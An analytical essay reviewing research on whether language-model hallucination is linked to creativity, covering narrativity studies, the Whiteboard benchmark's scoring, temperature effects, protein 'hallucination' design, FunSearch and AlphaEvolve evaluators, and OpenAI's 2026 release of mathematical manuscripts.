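
Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confabulation* that hallucination may be a resource. They describe confabulation as a storytelling impulse, much like the one people have when making sense of events. If they are right, false replies should read more like stories than true replies do.

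To test this, they took three collections of dialogue replies that other researchers had labelled as hallucinated or not. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to tell stories from other text. A reply's "narrativity" score, between 0 and 1, is the classifier's estimated probability that the reply is a story. The last column of the table, calculated from their published figures, gives the gap in standard deviations of the scores.

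| Collection | Who wrote the false replies | False | Truthful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | people | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.56 |
| BEGIN | people and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.52 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, on instruction | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.11 |

A gap of 0.56 is moderate. In a random pair of one false and one truthful FaithDial reply, the false one would have the higher score about 65% of the time. For HaluEval, it would about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Over all 43,842 replies, the estimated chance that a reply is hallucinated rises only from 65% to 69% as narrativity increases from 0.4 to 0.7.

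The evidence on coherence is weaker. Sui and colleagues conclude that hallucinated outputs are also more coherent, but their published test relates coherence to narrativity, not to hallucination. Narrativity accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in coherence. The links from hallucination to narrativity and from narrativity to coherence are too weak to establish that false replies are more coherent than true ones, and the researchers decline to claim that narrativity causes coherence.

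The origin of the replies matters more than the size of the gap. The false replies in *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) come from conversations in which one person used Wikipedia to answer another's questions. In one example, someone asks "Do you surf?" and the other person replies that they absolutely love it. This counts as a partial hallucination because the Wikipedia passage doesn't support it. A classifier trained to recognise Reddit stories will give personal anecdotes high scores, but these anecdotes do little to explain why a language model invents a court case.

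Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) created the false replies in *HaluEval* by telling ChatGPT to write plausible falsehoods and then choose the most convincing ones. Only BEGIN contains falsehoods that models produced without being told to, and it mixes them with human writing.

Narrativity is also a poor measure of creativity, since a story can contain nothing new, as in a retelling of *Cinderella*, and original work such as a proof may not be a story. The finding fits the idea that some falsehoods have a storytelling style, but it doesn't show that they contain better or newer ideas than truthful replies.

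FaithDial even offers some evidence that removing hallucinations need not reduce creativity. Dziri and colleagues paid workers to rewrite the false replies so that the Wikipedia passage supported them. Hallucinations fell from 71.4% of the original replies to 5.6% of a checked sample of the new ones. The new replies also copied less of the passage's wording, which the researchers use as a measure of creativity, though this is partly because they had forbidden the workers to copy. But models trained on the rewritten replies were also more faithful, and human judges found them more engaging.

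### How Whiteboard scores an answer

Tang and colleagues built a benchmark called Whiteboard to separate invention that the prompt allows from invention it doesn't. They gave the same 80 prompts to 79 models from 18 developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model answered each prompt once, with any reasoning mode switched off. This produced 6,229 usable answers out of an expected 6,320.

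The prompts cover eight tasks, such as finding unusual uses for an object, making a repair with a few listed tools, proposing a hypothesis from evidence and writing a short story. The answers receive seven kinds of imagination score and ten kinds of hallucination score.

One story prompt, "The Broken Compass", works as follows:

1. The prompt supplies facts. Priya remembers left and right by touch, the marble floor has raised cracks, and visitors must leave without panic. It also sets constraints, for example that the compass stays broken and no emergency crew arrives. The model may invent sensory details, dialogue and small actions.
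2. In one model's story, Priya feels the cracks in the floor and uses them as a map to the exit. The fact sheet doesn't suggest this, but it contains everything the idea needs.
3. Software takes many small measurements of a story, such as whether it keeps the constraints and whether it contains unsupported details. No language model acts as a judge.
4. Fixed weights combine these measurements into an imagination score and several hallucination scores. This story got a top imagination score and no marks for unsupported detail.

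Another prompt, "The Fog Market", concerns Otto, who can identify coins by their weight and must return a lost pouch. One model wrote that Otto recognised the coins as those used at Sima's spice stall, and that Sima knew the owner. The facts supported neither claim, and a coin's weight can't reveal where someone spends it. The software marked both claims as hallucinations.

If a novelist wrote in the notes for *Marlow v. Pennick Ferries* that a storm took the luggage, a scene in which a porter stole it would score lower on Whiteboard. Whiteboard doesn't test whether the same model would cite *Marlow* to a lawyer as a real case. Tang and colleagues had a separate task for plain factual questions, but the 80 prompts didn't include it.

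### Results across 79 models

The researchers calculated each score in three versions. The raw version combines the measurements directly. The gated version multiplies the imagination score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the answer kept to the prompt's limits. The residual version then subtracts part of the hallucination score:

gated = raw × g

residual = gated − βH

Here g is the gate, H is the average hallucination score on the same task, and β is a fixed coefficient.

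They then compared the models' rankings on each pair of scores. A rank correlation of 1 means the models come in the same order on both scores, −1 means the reverse order, and 0 means no relation. They left out one kind of hallucination, contradictions between tasks, which gave 7 × 9 pairs in three versions, or 189 correlations. They counted a correlation only if it stayed significant after correcting for the large number of tests, both on its own and under two further controls.

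Twenty-three correlations passed, and 22 of them were negative. Many of the negative ones are different versions of the same pair, so the 22 cover nine distinct pairs. The table gives five of these nine and the one positive pair. A dash means the correlation didn't pass.

| Imagination score | Hallucination score | Raw | Gated | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story based on a fact sheet | Unsupported detail | −0.60 | −0.66 | −0.56 |
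| Consequences of an impossible premise | Broken logic or physics | −0.56 | −0.59 | −0.61 |
| Creative code | Conflict with the task's facts | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.60 |
| Hypothesis from evidence | Wrong or missing citation | – | −0.51 | −0.69 |
| Analogy | Feature wrongly carried over | – | −0.72 | −0.81 |
| Analogy | Unsupported detail | – | +0.27 | – |

Tang and colleagues attribute the positive result to chance, which is plausible because it only just passed the significance threshold. Of the 189 correlations, 166 didn't pass, and the median in each version was between −0.10 and −0.14, so the typical relation between a kind of imagination and a kind of hallucination was weak.

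The pattern was more uniform when the researchers combined the scores and analyzed each prompt separately. The models' scores varied enough for a comparison on 55 of the 80 prompts. All 55 correlations between creativity and hallucination were negative, 54 of them significantly, with a median of −0.63, so the models that gave more imaginative answers to a prompt usually had fewer hallucinations.

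Two people also rated the answers for imagination and hallucination (unsupported content) without seeing the software's scores. Those scores correlated with their average ratings at 0.72 for imagination and 0.69 for hallucination. The agreement isn't fully independent, because the researchers had used one rater's judgments to tune the scoring. The correlations with the other rater alone were still good, at 0.71 for imagination and 0.63 for hallucination.

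However, the human ratings barely reproduced the main finding. Across models, the software's overall imagination and hallucination scores correlated at −0.41. The human ratings correlated at −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to +0.11), so the true correlation could be zero. The researchers suggest that a single five-point rating may be too coarse to detect the relation, and acknowledge that human ratings have not confirmed its strength. Still, the human ratings give little sign that more imaginative models hallucinate more.

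### How much follows from the definition

Whiteboard gives full credit for imagination only when an answer keeps to the prompt's constraints, and it counts breaking them as hallucination. Part of the negative relation between imagination and hallucination may therefore come from how they are scored. Suppose two equally unusual answers both have a raw imagination score of 0.8. If one keeps every constraint and the other breaks some, so that its score is multiplied by a gate of 0.5, their final imagination scores are 0.8 and 0.4.

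The residual version makes this worse. Suppose imagination and hallucination are unrelated and vary equally across models. Subtracting βH from the imagination score produces a correlation with H of

−β / √(1 + β²)

With β at 0.5, the correlation is −0.45, even though the original scores were unrelated. Whiteboard also adjusts the hallucination score for creativity, and using the same coefficient there would bring the correlation to −0.8, ignoring the rule that keeps scores between 0 and 1. The strongest published result, −0.81 for analogies, comes from the adjusted scores, and the same pair didn't pass with the raw scores.

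Tang and colleagues tried to rule out an artefact by holding constant any measurement that fed into both scores. The main results had no such measurement, so the control left the correlations essentially unchanged. This rules out direct overlap between the formulas, but two scores that share no measurement can still be opposites. For example, a school could calculate attendance from days present and absence from days missed, and the two would have a correlation of −1. The story task uses one measurement of support in the fact sheet and another of details without support, so the two are close to opposites.

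The raw version is the best answer to this objection because it uses neither the gate nor the subtraction. Six pairs passed in it, with correlations from −0.51 to −0.60. But most of the raw imagination scores probably still include some measure of support, and the raw results are the least stable. When the researchers removed one developer's models at a time, only one of the six results survived in the worst case. They conclude that the raw version can't support any claim by itself.

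The definition still allows an answer to score high for both imagination and broken logic. In a task about a world where footsteps glow for a minute, one model invented security systems that detect the glow. The software gave this answer a top score for imagination, and also a top score for broken logic because the prompt had ruled out any magic beyond the footsteps. The results would have been different if imaginative models had often given answers like this.

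A fairer test would correlate hallucination with novelty alone. Whiteboard already measures how rare some answers are compared with a bank of common ones, so researchers could repeat the analysis without any measure of support. If the correlation stayed negative, it could not be explained by a definition of creativity that includes support. A positive correlation would mean that more novel answers tend to contain more hallucination, which the current scores don't show.

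### The control for general ability

A more capable model might write better stories and also follow instructions more carefully, without either skill affecting the other. This explanation may apply especially to Whiteboard because some of its hallucination scores count failures other than false statements. In one programming task, a model wrote its reasoning before the data object that the prompt required. The software couldn't read the answer and recorded a kind of hallucination, though the model had asserted nothing false. Another score counts needless refusals. A model that follows instructions badly will therefore lose points for both imagination and accuracy.

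Tang and colleagues controlled for each model's ability, using its score on a public leaderboard where they had one and otherwise its average on the other kinds of imagination. This weakened the overall correlation from −0.41 to −0.09, reducing the shared variation from about 17% to less than 1%, so ability could account for most of the overall relation.

The researchers object that their measure of ability is partly a measure of imagination, so the control removes some of what they want to study. This is reasonable, but it also means that they have no clean measure of ability to rule out the simpler explanation. The correlations for separate pairs weakened less under the control. Among the raw results, the correlation between stories and unsupported detail went only from −0.60 to −0.51, while the one between impossible premises and broken logic went from −0.56 to −0.39. Controlling for a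 rough measure of ability removes only part of ability's influence, so the real correlations may be closer to zero.

The controls are therefore not enough to support the word "antidote", which implies that making a model more imaginative would reduce its hallucinations. The study did not test this. Tang and colleagues say in their limitations that the results are correlations and that a causal claim would need an experiment that trains a model to be more imaginative. The results do count against the view that a more imaginative model must be less trustworthy, because only one weak positive result among 189 correlations passed.

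### Why temperature studies can point the other way

He and colleagues found that errors and different correct answers both rise with temperature. That seems to contradict Whiteboard, but the two studies make different comparisons. A temperature study compares a model with itself at different settings. Whiteboard compares different models. In this invented example, both patterns are true at once:

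| Model | Temperature | Creativity score | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 30 | 20% |
| A | 1.0 | 36 | 26% |
| A | 1.5 | 40 | 34% |
| B | 0.5 | 55 | 6% |
| B | 1.0 | 61 | 9% |
| B | 1.5 | 66 | 14% |

Raising the temperature makes each model more creative and less accurate, and within each model, creativity and errors have a correlation of about +0.98. But at every temperature, B is more creative than A and makes fewer errors, so the correlation across all six rows is about −0.68. Similarly, anyone makes more mistakes when typing faster, but professional typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners.

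Real models behave somewhat like this on a related pair of measures, originality and quality. Padmakumar and colleagues found a trade-off between the two within one model, OLMo-7B-Instruct. When they told it to avoid ideas it had already used in a story, the share of six-word sequences absent from its training data rose from 68% to 73%, but quality fell from 0.85 to 0.74.

Comparing a small model with a larger one gave a different result. On problems that call for an unusual use of everyday objects, OLMo-7B was about as original as OLMo-1B (52% and 51% of five-word sequences were new), but its quality score was higher (0.46 versus 0.28). The quality score rewarded solutions that used only the available objects and were physically possible, so it overlaps with Whiteboard's definition of hallucination, though it doesn't measure false claims.

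Whiteboard provides less evidence for a model like B than its main finding suggests. Of the 79 models, the 21 that the researchers classed as "frontier" did not differ reliably from the rest in imagination or hallucination. But the frontier group includes small models such as GPT-4.1 nano, so it is a poor guide to ability. The 80 prompts also couldn't separate most individual models. Among the 58 models with complete results, only 54 of 1,653 pairs differed reliably in imagination.

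Tang and colleagues describe their finding as a regularity within models, but their design can't establish this. Each of the 55 prompt-by-prompt correlations compares different models' single answers to the same prompt, so it can't show whether a particular model hallucinates more when it is more inventive.

The researchers ran 43 models at temperatures of both 0.85 and 0, so they have some of the data for a comparison within models. The correlation across models was −0.33 at 0.85 and −0.72 at 0. The researchers don't report whether each model's imagination and hallucination scores rose or fell together between the two settings. If both scores fell in most models at a temperature of 0, Whiteboard would contain the same two patterns as the invented table.

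Someone who can change only the temperature may be unable to avoid the trade-off within a model. A developer can also change the training, which might turn a model like A into one like B, but comparing existing models can't show that any particular training method would do this. To find out, researchers could collect many answers per prompt from one model before and after training it to avoid false claims, score novelty and support separately, and compare the two versions at several temperatures. If the trained version made fewer errors at the same level of novelty, the training would have improved the trade-off, which lowering the temperature can't do.

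## Scientific discovery systems that invent first and check afterwards

Whiteboard counts unsupported details against an answer, but a scientist may want a program to produce thousands of unsupported ideas if a test can pick out the good ones. Several discoveries came about this way, and people cite them as evidence that hallucination is useful. Protein designers call one of their methods "hallucination".

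### Proteins designed by "hallucination"

A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, as *Protein engineering* notes, and a random one almost never folds into a definite shape. Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021), in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, searched for chains that do. They used trRosetta, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence:

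1. A program generates a random sequence of 100 amino acids. The network predicts the distances between them, but for a random sequence these predictions are vague.
2. The program swaps one randomly chosen amino acid for another and runs the network again.
3. If the new predictions are sharper, the program keeps the change. It sometimes also keeps a change that makes them vaguer, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
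4. After about 20,000 steps, the predictions are usually at least as sharp as those for natural proteins. Software then turns them into a three-dimensional model.

The measure of sharpness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's prediction p and a background distribution q, which reflects only the protein's length and how far apart two amino acids are in the chain:

D = Σ p(d) × ln(p(d)/q(d))

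The sum runs over the possible distances d. If there were four possible distances and the background gave each 25%, a prediction of 25% for each would score 0. A prediction of 97% for one distance and 1% for each of the others would score about 1.22.

The name comes from image programs such as Google's DeepDream, which alter a picture until a network recognises, say, a face in it. People call the results hallucinations because they show nobody's actual face. In protein design, the word means a sequence designed by a program, which researchers can test in the laboratory, rather than a false claim. trRosetta is also not a language model.

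Anishchenko and colleagues produced 2,000 protein designs and tested 129 by putting synthetic genes into bacteria. Only 27 (21%) yielded proteins that stayed in solution as single molecules or small clusters, and measurements of all 27 fitted the predicted type of structure. The team worked out three structures in detail, and all three resembled the designs, though one protein crystallised only after the researchers altered its surface.

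The laboratory test was necessary because software alone overestimated how many designs would work. In a separate physics-based simulation, 82 of the 129 designs folded into roughly the intended shape, but at least 55 of those 82 failed in the laboratory.

Later work improved the method. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, designed proteins that join into rings and other symmetric structures, and seven crystal structures very closely matched the designs. *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets* reports that about 74% of some 28,000 designs passed computer checks, compared with 0.39% for an older method on a simpler problem. The new sequences were unrelated to natural ones, so a generator can fail less often without giving up novelty. Both percentages come from software, though, and the first study showed that laboratory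 results can differ widely from software checks.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

FunSearch is a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to work on mathematical problems. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) treat confabulation as an obstacle to discovery and pair the model with an evaluator to overcome it.

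One of their problems, on cap sets, is to choose as many points as possible, with no three on a line, from a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points are on a line if their sum in each coordinate is divisible by 3. On a flat grid of nine points, the most is four, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A program that added (2,2) to these would fail, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) are on a line.

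The language model writes programs that build such sets. As *Materials science in the era of large language models* describes, a small validation program checks whether each set is valid and how large it is, and the model then combines features of the best programs into new ones. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. Although such a set is very hard to find, a computer can easily check one by examining 130,816 pairs of points, because each pair has only one possible third point on its line.

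AlphaEvolve, a later DeepMind system, applies the same idea to longer programs and more kinds of problem. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model producing mutations and the evaluator measuring fitness. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database for the next round, and the selection also favours a varied population.

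The evaluator can only test what its writer thought to include. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and rewards that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. Much of the human work in these discoveries therefore went into designing the evaluator.

### What a check does to unreliable proposals

Suppose each of a system's proposals has a 10% chance of being valid. If the system states one as fact, it will be wrong 90% of the time. If it instead makes ten independent proposals and a perfect check sorts them, the chance that at least one is valid is

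1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The generator is equally unreliable with or without the check. With the check, the user gets no proposal 35% of the time but never gets an invalid one.

The 65% figure assumes that the proposals are independent. If the ten are near-copies of one idea, they are all valid or all invalid, and the chance of success drops back to 10%. If they fall into three such groups, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. On average, one proposal in ten is still valid, but the valid ones are concentrated in fewer batches. Variety therefore raises the chance that a batch contains a valid proposal, without making any single proposal more reliable.

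A weak check causes a different problem by accepting invalid proposals. The last column below gives the share of accepted proposals that are invalid, over many batches of ten.

| Proposals | Check | Chance of accepting at least one valid proposal | Invalid share of accepted proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Perfect | 65% | 0% |
| Three groups of near-copies | Perfect | 27% | 0% |
| Ten near-copies | Perfect | 10% | 0% |
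| Independent | Accepts 10% of invalid proposals | 65% | 47% |
| Independent | Accepts 10% of invalid proposals and rejects 20% of valid ones | 57% | 53% |

Even if a check catches nine errors in ten, almost half of what it accepts is wrong, because invalid proposals are nine times as common as valid ones. The rarer the valid proposals, the better the check has to be. If only one proposal in 1,000 is valid, a check that accepts 1% of the invalid ones still lets through about ten of them for every valid one.

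### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

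Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs that are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If each group has one main result, about 156 main results are formally checked and 216 are not.

A Lean check rules out a faulty step, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they care about. Techno-Science adds that the check doesn't establish whether a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked through 30 manuscripts close to his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

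The unchecked manuscripts are closer to hallucination in the ordinary sense, because a paper that presents an invalid argument as a proof makes a false claim. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

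Accounts differ on who noticed the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The second Infobae article also quotes Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The three withdrawals are therefore only a minimum count of flawed manuscripts and can't be used to calculate an error rate.

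OpenAI labeled the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. That is much better than presenting every paper as an established theorem, but the warning covers hundreds of results, and readers can't judge from it how likely any particular proof is to fail. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

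We also can't determine from the release how often the model asserts false results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published the results it judged significant enough. If each of the 372 groups answers one problem, the release covers roughly 9% of about 4,000 problems, but the other 91% could include correct minor results, admissions of failure and confident false claims in any proportion. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

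Two earlier releases show how much the choice of what to publish matters. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented a selection of ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. A reader who saw only those results would think the system never erred. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* gave an internal model's attempts at all ten problems in a research-level challenge. After experts commented, Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that at least five attempts were likely correct, but that one the company had been confident about was wrong.

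### Ideas that are expensive to test

In many fields, testing one idea takes months. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, studied what happens when people can judge ideas only by reading them. They recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Some wrote research ideas, and others reviewed these alongside a language model's ideas without knowing which were which.

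The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones, with an average score of 5.64 out of 10 against 4.84, but slightly less feasible. However, only about 200 of the 4,000 initial ideas the model generated on each topic were distinct.

Si and colleagues acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and they proposed a second study in which researchers would carry out the ideas. In that study, published in 2025 as *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each took a randomly assigned idea from a human or a machine, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the projects blind.

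Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. This closed the gap between the two groups, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Forty-three projects in one field are too few to establish which source of ideas is better, but they show that a reader's impression of novelty was a weak check.

Neither study measured hallucination. The researchers had asked for new ideas, and nobody had claimed that the ideas would work, so the ones that failed were not hallucinations. The results concern the value of invention when ideas can't be tested easily, and that value was lower than the first ratings suggested.

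### False descriptions of molecules

A drug-discovery experiment more directly supports the idea that false statements can be useful. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe molecules from SMILES strings, which represent a molecule's structure as text (ethanol is "CCO"). The descriptions were often wrong. The researchers added them to prompts that asked a model to predict a property of the molecule, then compared its predictions with known answers.

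They tested seven models on five datasets. The descriptions significantly improved accuracy for some models, including Falcon3-Mamba-7B, which beat every baseline. Descriptions by GPT-4o helped most consistently. Larger models gained more, while temperature made little difference.

Yuan and colleagues also identified more than 18,000 "beneficial" hallucinations, most notably false statements about a molecule's structure. To judge whether hallucinations help overall, we also need to count the harmful ones. Suppose a model gets 6,000 of 10,000 yes-or-no predictions right, and some irrelevant text reverses a random tenth of its answers. On average, the text would correct 400 wrong answers and spoil 600 right ones. Counting only the 400 corrections would make the text look helpful, even though accuracy fell from 60% to 58%.

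The overall gains in accuracy are better evidence, but they don't show that the false statements caused the improvement. True details in the descriptions may also have helped, or the descriptions may have prompted the model to use what it had learned about similar molecules. The researchers conjecture that false statements about structure may raise the model's confidence. Isolating the effect of the errors would require correcting them in each description while keeping its length and style, then checking whether the predictions got worse. Even if they did, the descriptions would be intermediate text inside a prediction system, and nobody would need to present them to a chemist as facts.

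### Whether discovery needs false assertions

A system that abstained whenever it was less than 50% sure would withhold all ten proposals in the example above, losing the 65% chance of finding at least one valid proposal. Models can learn to state their confidence, so the system could instead label each proposal with a confidence of 10%, and the check would find the same valid ones as it would without the labels.

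In FunSearch, the evaluator runs each program and measures the result, so any confidence expressed in the model's output doesn't affect the score. Nor did anyone's confidence in Anishchenko and colleagues' protein designs affect whether bacteria could produce them. These discoveries required a generator that was allowed to be wrong, but nobody had to believe its output before it was tested.

Published successes can't settle whether hallucination and creativity are one capacity, because they would look the same either way. Suppose 100 laboratories each test ten proposals, and each proposal has a 10% chance of being valid. About 65 laboratories will find at least one valid proposal and publish it. Someone who reads only those 65 papers may conclude that free invention usually works, though about 900 of the 1,000 proposals were invalid. The papers also can't show whether the systems had to state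 their proposals as confident claims, since the same proposals labelled as guesses would have led to the same 65 papers.

Training a model to label its guesses might still change which guesses it makes. Researchers could test this by running one model in an AlphaEvolve-style loop before and after such training, with the same evaluator and the same number of proposals, and counting the distinct valid solutions. Fewer solutions after training would be evidence that the training had made the model less inventive. None of the studies behind the discoveries described here included this comparison.
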